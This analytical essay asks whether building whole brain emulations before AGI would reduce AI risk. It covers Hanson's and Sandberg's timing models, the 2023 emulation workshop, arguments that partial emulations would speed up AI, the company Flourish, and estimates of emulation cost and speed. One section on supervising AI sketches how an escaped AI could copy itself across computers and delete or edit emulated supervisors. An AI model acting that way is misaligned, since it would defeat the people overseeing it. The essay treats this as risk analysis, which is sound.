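If the first emulation needs a billion-dollar computer to run at human speed, a few organisations may build one, but emulations will be too expensive to replace many human workers. Their number then grows as computing gets cheaper, and governments have years to decide who may copy whom. If the first emulation instead arrives when that much computing costs \$100, millions of emulations could start work almost at once.

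Hanson used the same mechanism in 1994 to argue that delay makes the transition more sudden and more unequal. He added that a sudden transition would carry more risk of military and social instability. He did not think the argument applied to every technology. He thought delaying machines that build things atom by atom would probably make their arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up.

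Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough, and roughly estimated how many emulations \$1 million could run at that point. When computing was the last to be ready, \$1 million could run between a thousandth of an emulation and one. When scanning or neuroscience was last, the number was often below a thousand, but it had a long tail reaching several billion.

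Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the scenarios, though the figure fell to 32% when Sandberg used different historical data on computers. He warns that the model largely reflects his own guesses. Still, the scenarios limited by computing tended to be the later ones in the model, so an early date is not enough to make the change gradual. That depends on whether scanning and neuroscience are ready before computing becomes cheap relative to what a brain needs.

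Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would increase the initial population of emulations. If scanning works long before anyone can interpret the results, many people's scans can accumulate in storage, and all of them could be emulated once the neuroscience is ready. If scanning is the last step to be developed, the first few people scanned may supply most of the copies. A larger founding group would make the future depend less on the character of any one person.

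This advice conflicts with the wish for a gradual change. If people are scanned long before anyone understands the scans, neuroscience comes last. Sandberg's model suggests that the breakthrough could then be sudden, with plenty of cheap computing already available. It might follow a long period without visible progress, after most people had stopped paying attention. This helps explain why Eckersley and Sandberg call the prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

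The order also affects how much warning people would get. 80,000 Hours expects emulation to be more predictable than other AI because researchers will probably emulate a roundworm long before a human. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, expects an unusually abrupt jump because emulation copies a finished technology instead of developing one. The commenter compares this to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's store of nanotechnology, where years of slightly better lockpicks achieve nothing until the door opens. Both could be right, depending on the bottleneck. If it is computing, researchers will be able to emulate small animals years before they can emulate a human, but if it is neuroscience, the step from animals to humans could be much quicker.

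Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger also depends on computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Thieves can already use stolen computing time to mine cryptocurrency, and with an emulation they could use it to run a workforce or an army of hackers. Eckersley and Sandberg lean tentatively towards publishing the methods and software, which they think would make emulation safer if emulations' computers can be kept secure but might make it more dangerous if they can't.

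### The two clocks

In Hanson's scenario, AGI arrives only a year or two after emulation, as biological humans experience time. An emulation running at the speed he considers typical would experience that interval as 1,000 to 2,000 years.

Hanson derives a similar figure in his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*. He estimates that, at past rates of progress, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Three centuries is twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every fifteen years. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which an emulation economy that doubles every month would complete in ten months. Emulations would experience a subjective career of a century or more during each doubling, so they would have at least ten subjective centuries before AGI.

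Hanson wrote the post to answer people who think AGI would follow emulation within hours. They argue that a million of the best AI researchers, each running at a million times human speed, could do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. He replies that such a workforce would cost at least as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. He adds that most innovation does not come from formal research, and that in some measured cases progress rose only with about the square root of the number of researchers.

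Those replies are good, but the estimate of two to four centuries was poor. A reader commented on the post that it has aged badly, and AI's rapid progress since then supports this. If AGI were instead ten years away at today's rate of growth when emulations arrived, that would be two thirds of a doubling, which the emulation economy would complete in about twenty days. At 1,000 times human speed, twenty days is 55 subjective years. Researchers could do a lot in that time, but it is closer to the length of a career than to that of a civilisation's history.

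### When AI developers speed up too

Extra subjective time helps only if it changes which work finishes first. Suppose that, at the present pace, developers need $C$ years to build AGI and safety researchers need $S$ years to learn how to make it safe. Emulation speeds up AI development by a factor $a$ and safety research by a factor $b$. Safety research finishes in time if

$$\frac{S}{b} \le \frac{C}{a}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{b}{a} \ge \frac{S}{C}$$

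If AGI takes 20 years to develop and safety methods take 40, speeding both up a thousandfold produces AGI in about a week and the safety methods a week too late. Gaining 1,000 or 2,000 subjective years therefore makes no difference by itself. For the safety methods to be ready in time, safety research has to speed up at least twice as much as AI development.

It might do so if AI development has to wait for computers more often. Hanson noted in 1994 that computers would seem slow to a fast emulation, and Salamon counts this as a technical advantage for safety. If thinking takes up a fraction $p$ of a project and the rest is waiting that emulation cannot shorten, then thinking $s$ times faster speeds up the whole project by

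$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If thinking takes up half the time in AI development and nine tenths in safety research, then at 1,000 times human speed AI development goes only about twice as fast, taking 10 years, while safety research goes about ten times as fast, taking 4. But if safety research also spends half its time waiting for experiments, it takes 20 years and again comes too late. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much safety research requires experiments on large AI systems, and theorists and experimenters will probably disagree about that. These figures are also based on a fixed supply of computers, whereas in Hanson's economy the supply would grow quickly.

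Deliberately choosing where the copies work could matter more. Suppose progress in each field rises with the square root of its workforce, as in Hanson's examples, and that 100 people work on safety and 100,000 on AI development. Adding 10,000 copied experts to safety research makes it ten times as fast, while adding them to AI development makes it only 5% faster. This favours safety if somebody who cares about it controls many of the early copies, but in an ordinary labour market the copies would go wherever the pay is highest.

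In Salamon's best example, one group controls emulation. She says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. If one project had a similar lead in emulation and enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 subjective years to design better safety measures. Its rivals would still be working at human speed, so the two factors in the inequality would no longer be equal. This is a real advantage if the leader spends the time on safety and nobody steals the technology.

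However, this advantage is hard to combine with a gradual transition. The lead is valuable only if computing is cheap enough to run many fast emulations, but Eckersley and Sandberg want emulation to arrive while computing is scarce and slow. A billion-dollar computer that can barely run one emulation at human speed gives its owners one extra researcher. Open methods, which Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour, would also shorten anybody's lead. People who support emulation first should probably count only one of these benefits, or at least not both in full.

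### Supervising AI in each order

Suppose AGI appears in a world without emulations and thinks 1,000 times faster than we do. In one day it can do nearly three years' worth of human thinking, and its supervisors have a few hours to check the results. To emulated supervisors running at the same speed, the AI would seem to work at an ordinary pace. They could question it, read its plans and stop it before it acted, and they could copy themselves if there was too much to read.

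Salamon also argues that emulated supervisors would have far longer to adjust to each improvement in hardware. She cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. At 1,000 times human speed, eighteen months is 1,500 subjective years. She thinks that potentially immortal people might take a longer view, and that people who had already lived through one technological upheaval might take the next one more seriously.

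Developing emulation before AI would also have disadvantages for supervision. An emulation economy would fill the world with computers, and an AI that escaped could copy itself across them immediately. Because emulated supervisors would be software, an AI that broke into their computers could delete them or edit their opinions, which it could not do as directly to biological humans. Running supervisors faster would also not make them cleverer, so if the AI had ideas beyond human understanding, they might not understand them even with 1,000 times as long to think.

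The choice of volunteers might make things worse. The first scans will destroy the brain and may well fail, so they will attract people with an unusual tolerance for risk, who may not be the best people to put in charge of dangerous AI. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early emulations might come from cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if legal permission to use their brains were easier to get. Those emulations would be selected for interest in cryonics rather than willingness to die in a risky scan. Emulation enthusiasts do seem more likely than most people to worry about AI, but that may change by the time companies are recruiting.

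Emulated supervisors would probably do better than biological ones against an AI of roughly human ability, as long as the computers running them were secure. Speed alone would help much less against an AI far beyond human ability, and the supervisors would need to become more capable.

### Improving an emulation step by step

Some advocates therefore hope to turn an emulation into a superhuman mind gradually, without losing its human values. Engineers would make many copies of one emulation, change each slightly, test them on difficult problems, keep the best and repeat the process. Salamon observes that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that anyone who finds a variation that works in software can copy it at once.

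Saving the original makes this approach more attractive. After every round, the earlier version and her colleagues could interview the new one and reject her if she had become cruel or indifferent. If testing a generation took a subjective year, then at 1,000 times human speed each generation would last about nine hours. Biological humans would be far too slow to supervise this, but emulated overseers would have a full subjective year to look for problems. The improved emulations might eventually understand their own minds well enough to continue modifying themselves safely, or they might stop and design a safe AI instead.

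But intelligence is much easier to test than decency. A process that selects the best problem-solvers can damage their values without anybody noticing, and Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Most random changes to a brain would also make it worse, so engineers would create many damaged people for each improved one. Someone willing to do this to thousands of copies of herself may not be someone we would want to make superhuman. Groups racing one another would be tempted to shorten or skip the interviews.

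A botched enhancement might also end differently from a botched AI. An AI with badly chosen goals might kill everyone. An altered human might keep some of her values and produce a world that is disappointing but much better than extinction, or keep a human capacity for malice and produce one that is worse than extinction.

Enhancement may not be available early anyway. If engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks, as Hanson assumes, then for most of their era emulations would be fast and numerous but not much cleverer than the people they were copied from. A more pessimistic view, in the 2026 memo, is that emulations are not a competitive starting point for building superintelligence at all.

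### What the 2023 workshop proposed

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire that May. Many people had recently come to expect AGI much sooner, and the participants discussed whether anyone could speed up emulation enough to help. According to the report, speeding up emulation as a strategy requires that AGI is not extremely close, that a concerted effort could make emulation arrive much sooner, and that this would not create other serious risks.

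David Dalrymple presented a plan for a world in which AGI is ten years away. He ruled out some popular methods, including electron microscopy with lipid stains, and favoured expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that microscopes can resolve finer detail. Fluorescent antibodies would help identify the receptors at each synapse. Experiments on living slices of human brain and small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue would help researchers connect structure with function, and AI would then estimate the quantities that scans of dead tissue miss. Automated slicing and many imaging machines running in parallel would let the project scale to a whole brain. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a later dialogue about the plan with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, the organiser called the plan "huge if true".

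Robert McIntyre of Nectome was even more optimistic. He suggested that uploading a human might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse might take a year and cost less than \$100 million. He hoped that transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, could learn to interpret the brain's structure, and he wanted to try the method on simpler brains first. More than three of those five years have passed, and the 2025 survey of the field still listed complete connectomes only for small animals.

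To avoid much of the neuroscience, one working group proposed recording video and audio of a mouse's whole life and training an artificial neural network to behave as that mouse would, at a cost of about \$10 million. This sounds like the language model trained on a diary, which imitates the diarist without having her memories. To test for this, the group proposed scanning the mouse's connectome afterwards to check whether the model was functionally equivalent to the animal, and comparing how the two responded to new tasks.

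Another group proposed using brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from a living brain or send them to it, instead of emulation. It planned several experiments in parallel, each costing less than \$1 million, with the first round taking less than six months. Some were meant to make human researchers more capable, and another was meant to discourage a superintelligent AI from forming internal states unlike those of a human brain. These ideas suit short timelines better than emulation does, because a partial success could be useful within a few years.

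The workshop also discussed how finished emulations might improve AI safety, by helping to supervise AI systems or by providing far more of the human judgements that developers use to train them than biological people can. Thiergart saw potential in emulation but warned that regulation and moral objections could slow it down. She also wanted researchers to keep some technical insights confidential, which is hard to reconcile with Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for openness.

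The money available was tiny compared with these plans. Participants voted to give the first prize, \$3,000, to a group preparing a survey of brain-imaging methods. Time was the more serious problem. Thiergart told the workshop that she had cut her estimate of the time to dangerous AI from ten years to five. So even if McIntyre was right about emulation, the first emulated human would have arrived at about the same time as the AI that the emulation was supposed to make safe, leaving no years to test it, copy it or let it do the research.

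## The case that pursuing emulation adds to AI risk

Participants in the 2023 workshop thought speeding up emulation made sense only if it would not create other serious risks. Critics think it would, for two different reasons. Some expect the world to be in more danger if emulation comes before AGI. Others would welcome a finished emulation but think the research will help AI developers long before it produces one. Someone could accept either objection without accepting the other.

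### Surviving two transitions

The best-known argument against developing emulation first comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). As 80,000 Hours summarises it, emulations may be less intelligent than other kinds of AI, so people may well build AGI anyway. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions, the arrival of emulation and the arrival of AGI, whereas there may be only one if AGI comes first.

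Emulation would bring dangers of its own. 80,000 Hours points out that emulations do not age, so their values could last for a very long time and, in the worst case, make a totalitarian state permanent. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that enhanced emulations would be far more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

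Whether two transitions are worse than one depends on how much the first changes the second. Let $a$ be the probability that AGI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) if it arrives first. Let $e$ be the probability that emulation causes one, and $b$ the probability that AGI does so in a world that has already survived emulation. Emulation first is safer if

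$$(1-e)(1-b) > 1-a, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad e < \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

Suppose AGI carries a 20% risk if it comes first and a 10% risk if it comes after emulation. If emulation itself carries a 5% risk, humanity has an 85.5% chance of surviving both transitions, compared with 80% if AGI comes first. If emulation carries a 15% risk, the chance falls to 76.5%, and going straight to AGI would be safer. The two paths are equally risky when emulation's own risk is about 11%.

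How much risk from emulation is worth accepting depends on how much emulation would reduce the risk from AGI. Someone who thinks it would cut that risk from 80% to 40% should prefer emulation first even if emulation itself has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 2% to 1% should accept only about a 1% chance of disaster from emulation. If emulation would do nothing to make AGI safer, any danger it brings adds to the total risk. Emulation might make AGI safer by providing copied researchers and fast supervisors, but faster AI development could cancel out their advantage.

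80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if we are pessimistic about the risks from other forms of AI and the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first. Many people who share that pessimism doubt that the research would have much effect on which comes first. If AGI will come first regardless, emulation research affects AI risk only through what it contributes before then.

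### Partial emulations come first

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this contribution would be bad. It appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum in 2026, evidently after early June, because it discusses a company whose funding the press reported on 4 June. Its author is probably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, because a commenter addresses the author as a coauthor of the paper on logical induction, and the author refers readers to notes posted under the name TsviBT. The author admits forming most of these opinions recently and being nowhere near an expert in neuroscience.

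The article accepts that a finished emulation would probably be worth the risk, since an emulated person might make herself more intelligent and then find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. But researchers can't build one in a single step. A brain contains many types of cell and circuit, and the processes in them take from milliseconds to days. Some of these are much easier to measure than others, so even a well-funded project will be able to reproduce some parts of the brain years before the rest.

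The article uses "partial emulation" very broadly, to include even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the tools for making one. A partial emulation need not speak, think or learn. The author accepts that a scanner could conceivably produce nothing useful for the first 95% of its development and then suddenly deliver a complete brain, but finds this very unlikely.

The next step in the argument is that AI developers would use the parts. A commenter suggested that a sensible project would begin with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse could never get out of control, however long it ran. The author replied that somebody else could take the emulated mouse's cortex, greatly enlarge it and train it with ordinary machine learning. The commenter answered that a superintelligence grown from a chimpanzee would probably be kinder than one grown from a language model. But anyone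 who took the chimpanzee's cortex could train it however they liked, and might not care how much of the original chimpanzee remained.

The article's most interesting argument comes up in the same exchange. Supporters of emulation want one because it could do something important that AI can't yet do. If they are right, they will have put an ability that AI lacks into a computer before they finish the emulation. If the unfinished work contains no such ability, they probably aren't very close to finishing.

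This is a serious problem for anybody who hopes that an emulated genius will out-think the AI companies, but less of one for those who want copies of a person they trust. They think AI lacks a character that people already know and have reason to rely on. An AI developer who stole half of an emulated woman's brain would not get half of her honesty, and might get no ability that existing AI lacked. An ability could also appear late because it depends on all the parts working together. So the argument shows that useful fragments are likely if emulation would give us new intellectual powers, but not how early they would appear.

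### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A project might try to finish sooner by using machine learning to estimate whatever it couldn't measure. One reason to expect this is that recording individual cells across a human brain will probably never be feasible, according to a 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The survey proposes learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then using that relationship to estimate the missing quantities in larger brains. Its leading example is a study by Holler and colleagues (2021), which found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex.

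*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that this recovers only one electrical quantity. That quantity doesn't show how the synapse changes over the following hours, which an emulation needs in order to learn. Researchers could instead adjust the unknown quantities until the whole model behaves correctly. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) and Cowley and colleagues (2024), both cited in the survey, did something like this with fruit fly models, setting some of the parameters by training the model on a task or on overall behaviour.

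Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and training stops once it finds one that works. The article describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves just like a human for thirty seconds but learns by rules that no human brain uses. She might pass an afternoon of interviews, but after a subjective year her memories and habits would be the product of those other rules, and nobody could say with confidence what she cared about.

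This weakens the main safety argument for emulation, that a copied person starts with human values. According to the article, training signals for usefulness are also much easier to find than signals for being human or good, so a project that relies on training will tend to make its system more capable without making it much more human. Such a project would also show AI developers how to take whatever pieces of the brain are available and train the rest.

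How bad this is depends on how much of the emulation has to come from training. If the wiring has been measured and training only has to estimate a few numbers, there is little room for an alien solution. There is a lot of room in the mouse emulation that one group at the 2023 workshop proposed, which would be a neural network trained on recordings of an animal's whole life. Learning the human update rules seems closer to the mouse case, because the microscopes that can show single synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same human synapses change from day to day.

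### A value curve with a long dip

The article combines these steps in a curve that plots how much good a project has done against how much of the problem it has solved. The curve soon drops below zero and stays there until the project has solved nearly everything, then rises sharply. The article puts the negative stretch at anywhere from 5% to 95% of the way. These figures are plainly illustrative, but the order of events matters. A very hard project will probably stall or run out of money while the curve is still below zero.

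There are several ways a project might try to avoid the dip, and the article rejects them all:

- It could leave out the slow learning processes, on the theory that they are the dangerous part. But then the emulation can't learn either, and the author guesses that a human who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a present-day language model.
- It could work in secret until the emulation is finished. The author doubts that a project of this size, lasting many years, could avoid leaks.
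- It could copy the brain without trying to understand it. But anyone who can copy a whole brain could already copy a piece of cortex, and outsiders could use the piece.

The last of these is less hopeless than the article suggests, because a project that copies a brain without understanding it at least produces no theory for others to read. Whether such a project is possible depends on how much understanding an emulation requires. *Superintelligence 18*, from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists this question as a topic for research. If emulation requires advanced cognitive neuroscience, the project would have to produce much of the knowledge that the article warns about.

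Some partial results could also be good. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience might be useful long before anyone completes an emulation, for instance by enabling fast brain-computer interfaces that help with AI safety. So the dip could be shallower than the curve implies, or include some high points. The commenter who worries about inequality thinks the curve is too optimistic at the other end, since a successful emulation might be dangerous too. The argument also doesn't estimate the depth of the dip, which could be shallow even if it lasts a long time.

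### Byrnes on wiring and learning

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has defended one part of this research, connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons. He thinks it would reveal little that helps people build AGI and quite a lot that might help them make it safe. He argued this in a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, and again in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, where he also made the comparison with Pong.

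In his view, most of the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and the danger is that somebody will work out how it operates. Finding out what an animal already knows is much less dangerous, because language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge. A connectome is a snapshot of a brain that has finished learning, so it mostly records what the animal knows and reveals little about how it learned.

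He adds that anything a whole-brain map might show about a small patch of cortex is probably already available in the tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and in MICrONS, a detailed public dataset. If that work has not revealed the cortex's algorithm, a bigger map of the same kind of tissue is unlikely to.

Byrnes wants to map the part of the brain he calls the Steering Subsystem, which contains the core of our innate drives. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. He says researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. A connectome could show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not explain compassion by itself. What they learned might help someone give an AI similar drives. He imagines a basic human connectome in about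 2040, or after 2050 if money is short.

The article's author only slightly believes this. Publishing a mouse connectome would probably make it easier to emulate a mouse, and a project aiming for a quick human emulation would map the cortex along with everything else. The author is also suspicious of this kind of argument. Many people have said that their work would speed up AI a little and make it much safer, but the results have been bad, and their funders couldn't predict this. The author compares the situation to a used-car lot that must contain a good car, but where the buyer can't tell which one it is. Byrnes agrees that the record is poor but thinks each case still needs an honest look. He says the amount of AI acceleration he would accept for safety research is "high but not infinite".

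Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about maps, but his defence applies much less well to modelling the brain. He explicitly agrees with the article about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, and this follows from his own reasoning. An emulation that can hold a job needs update rules, and finding those rules for the human cortex is very close to finding out how it learns, which is the discovery he fears.

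### What neuroscience has given AI so far

If knowledge of the brain were very useful to AI developers, one might expect them to have used more of it by now. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts twenty major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. It finds a strong influence on only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that made computers good at recognising images. It finds a weak connection for five more and none for the other thirteen, which include backpropagation (the standard way of training a network) and the transformer.

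Even the weak connections may overstate how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. One of them is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. Richard Sutton developed it in 1988 from behavioural psychology and mathematics. The idea went from AI to neuroscience nearly a decade later, with evidence that dopamine neurons do something similar.

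The memo turns this record into an estimate of how much \$100 million of emulation funding would speed up AI. Let $F$ be the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, $N$ the annual spending on neuroscience relevant to computation, and $T$ the number of years until AGI. Neuroscience then contributes $FT$ years of progress at a cost of $NT$, so \$100 million brings AGI forward by

$$FT \times \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{NT} = F \times \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{N} \text{ years}$$

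The time until AGI cancels out. The memo's central values are 3% for $F$ and about \$1.4 billion for $N$, which give 0.8 days. Its low and high cases give 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3% is a judgement. The memo's tally suggests about 20% over the whole history of the field and 5% over the past fifteen years, with almost nothing in the last five. The author thinks zero is the most likely value, but the average has to allow for a surprise. A 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years would save one year per decade on average, making $F$ 10%, which the memo calls generous. The author says Claude, Anthropic's language model, mostly wrote the appendix containing this calculation. The result is no more reliable than its inputs, but they are reasonable and easy to change.

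The net-harm article explains the historical record by arguing that neuroscience is hard and has not got very far, so AI developers have had little to take from it. That may be true, but then the record is not evidence for or against the article's theory. Another commenter raises a comparison that is more awkward for the article. Researchers can already read every internal value in a language model, and this has not given them a theory of how it thinks, so complete data about a brain might be just as unhelpful. The author could reply that nobody needs a theory to copy a piece of cortex and train it, so the article's case depends heavily on whether partial emulations would run and learn.

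### Flourish

The article offers one piece of current evidence, a company called Flourish. It says Flourish has \$500 million and quotes one of the company's neuroscientists, who wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

Press reports support this. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises \$500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company raised \$500 million at a valuation of \$2.5 billion, with about a fifth coming from Bezos and the rest from investors including Alphabet's investment arm GV. *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, on the French site Developpez.com, names the founders as Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams and describes biological experiments meant to find the fundamental algorithm of thought. SiliconANGLE and RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* both rely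 on reporting by Wired, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would be.

Flourish wants to build brain-inspired AI, which borrows algorithms from the brain without emulating a particular person. SiliconANGLE says this AI should need much less power than language models. According to 80,000 Hours, Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI less safe than other kinds. The worry is that such a system might contain powerful mechanisms that its makers only partly understood, without having the motives of any particular human.

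Flourish's methods still overlap with emulation. RBC-Ukraine reports that the company is buying electron microscopes and studying cortical columns, the small repeated circuits of the cortex. It expects to need seven to ten years to build a full analogue of the human brain. Much sooner, it hopes to sell a memory system, modelled on the hippocampus, that would let AI models keep learning while people use them. If anyone worked out the update rules for an emulated hippocampus, Flourish would presumably be interested in them.

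There is little evidence that the approach works. RBC-Ukraine mentions research in which a fruit fly's neural network was ten times more efficient than a transformer, but doesn't specify the task or the measure. For now, Flourish shows that somebody would eagerly try to use partial emulations, but not whether they would succeed. Half a billion dollars is also small compared with the \$100–200 billion in yearly AI research and development spending given in the 2026 memo.

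The article says a second group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the year on the EA Forum, describes a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao at the Astera Institute, with more than \$600 million in funding. The total is similar, but it is spread over a decade, and the programme studies how the brain produces conscious experience as well as intelligent behaviour. That sounds less like a plan to build AI than Flourish's does.

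These groups make it more likely that somebody would exploit the results of emulation research. But they may also find the brain's algorithms without that research, and the author concedes that if they did, an emulation project could add little danger and might be worth racing to finish.

### From a day to "very harmful"

The memo's estimate and the article's verdict are mostly compatible, despite appearing to contradict each other, because the estimate is of what \$100 million would do on average and the verdict is about what would happen if a project made serious progress. Suppose a grant of that size has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a discovery that brings AGI forward by five years, and otherwise does nothing. On average it brings AGI forward by 0.9 days, which is nearly harmless, although the discovery itself would be terrible.

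The memo and the article still disagree about how emulation research compares with other neuroscience. The memo assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI about as much as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. According to the article, ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon, and emulation research is dangerous because it aims at them. If a dollar of emulation research were ten times as useful to AI developers as the memo assumes, the central estimate would rise to eight days. If half of future AI progress also came from neuroscience, instead of 3%, the estimate would rise to about four months.

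The second of those assumptions depends on when and how AGI arrives. The memo predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. If today's methods produce it that soon, insights from the brain will mostly come too late to matter much. The article says AGI will more likely than not take over twenty years, but admits that almost nobody agrees. That would leave far more time for today's methods to stall and for developers to try other approaches.

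The author also considers a world that has agreed to stop developing AGI. One commenter argued that emulation research couldn't matter much to AI companies, because they are already making rapid progress and a ban would stop them from using it. The author replied that small-scale theoretical work is the hardest thing for a ban to stop, and that emulation research would let such work continue under another name. This seems right, and the memo's average is least informative under such a ban, because the other sources of AI progress would have slowed down.

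Bringing AGI forward by even a day could do more harm than good, since the chance that the grant changes which technology comes first may also be tiny. In the earlier example, emulation coming first improved humanity's chances by 5.5 percentage points. Suppose that each year AGI is brought forward adds one percentage point to the risk, because people have less time to prepare. To break even, a grant that brings AGI forward by 0.8 days needs about a 1 in 2,500 chance of making emulation come first, and a programme that brings it forward by a year needs about a 15% chance.

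On present evidence, the smaller figure is more believable for a \$100 million grant, because AI has advanced very quickly with hardly any recent help from neuroscience. But it isn't obvious that \$100 million would buy even a 1 in 2,500 chance of a human emulation before AGI. The memo's author, who thinks the harm is negligible, also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then.

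## The case that emulations could not compete with AI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that if somebody emulated a human in a world that already had AGI, the emulation would have very little to do. It would cost far more per hour than an AI that could do the same work or a living professional. If so, Hanson's economy would never start, because he assumes that copies are cheap.

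### What one mind costs to run

The estimate begins with a detailed model of the brain from the 2025 survey of the field, roughly level 5 on the roadmap's scale. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so a computer running it at the speed of a living brain has to update 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. These updates account for nearly all of the computation, which totals $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. That would take about 200,000 H100s, an AI chip that NVIDIA released in 2022. The chips would also have to fetch the data for every synapse from memory at every step, which raises the number of chips needed to between 400,000 and a million.

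Most of this computation is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a typical synapse receives no signal in more than 99.9% of the steps. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives might run the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again. About 5,000 chips could then do the processing.

But the computer still has to store every synapse, including the idle ones. With the extra variables that allow them to learn, the synapses take up about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. One emulation therefore needs about 40,000 chips, which cost \$80,000 an hour at the memo's rental price of \$2 per chip-hour. The central estimate of 20,000 chips and \$40,000 an hour assumes that engineers can delete the weakest synapses, a little under half of them, without doing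 harm. Nobody has validated this for a simulation of this kind, and the assumption is questionable when the aim is to preserve a particular person. The lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, assumes that engineers can delete even more.

At \$40,000 an hour, running one emulation around the clock would cost \$350 million a year. The memo estimates that emulations could run at one to five times human speed, so an hour of human-equivalent thought would cost between \$8,000 and \$40,000. A skilled professional costs about \$200 an hour, 40 to 200 times less. Emulations compare much worse with AI. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. Each copy can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while the emulation would need several hours.

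There would also be very few emulations. The author expects the world to have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If those chips ran nothing else, they could run 2,000 emulations, far too few to lower anybody's wages.

The author calls these estimates rough and made them with extensive help from Claude. They could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, since nobody knows which details of the brain an emulation can leave out. The H100 rental price used in them is already too low. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at \$2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying \$2.74 an hour in mid-October, and the median advertised price was \$3.53. At \$2.74, the central estimate rises to about \$55,000 an hour.

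### Why emulations would be slow

The speed estimate uses the same 20,000 chips. Each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs 11 microseconds to update them, and all the chips have to exchange signals before any can begin the next step. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds, which is ample. At five times human speed, it can take 20, which leaves nine for communication. At ten times human speed, it can take only 10, which is too short even to update the neurons.

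Adding chips would leave each chip fewer neurons to simulate, though it would cost more. But at 100 times human speed, a simulation step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message's round trip across the network, so adding more chips would no longer speed up the emulation.

The communication limit may be less strict than this. Signals between distant parts of a brain take a millisecond or more to arrive, so chips that model distant regions could exchange messages every ten steps instead of every step. That might make 100 times human speed possible for anyone who could pay for a much larger machine. At the 1,000 times human speed in Hanson's scenario, a one-millisecond delay in the brain would give the chips only a microsecond to deliver a message, so communication would limit speed again.

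Memory also limits speed, and by the memo's own figures it makes the top speed doubtful. If the average synapse receives one signal a second, the computer has to read about 2 petabytes and write them back every second. At five times human speed, that comes to 20 petabytes of traffic a second. The 20,000 chips could move about 60 petabytes a second in ideal conditions, but the data here would be scattered, which cuts that to 10–30%. So five times human speed would use all the available bandwidth or more. Two or three times seems a safer guess, which puts an hour of thought at \$13,000 to \$20,000. Nobody has come close to even human speed at this scale. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips took about two minutes to simulate one second.

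This badly weakens the case for emulation as a safety measure, much of which relied on emulations keeping pace with a fast AI. Each calendar day, supervisors running at five times human speed would have five subjective days to check nearly three years' worth of the AI's thinking.

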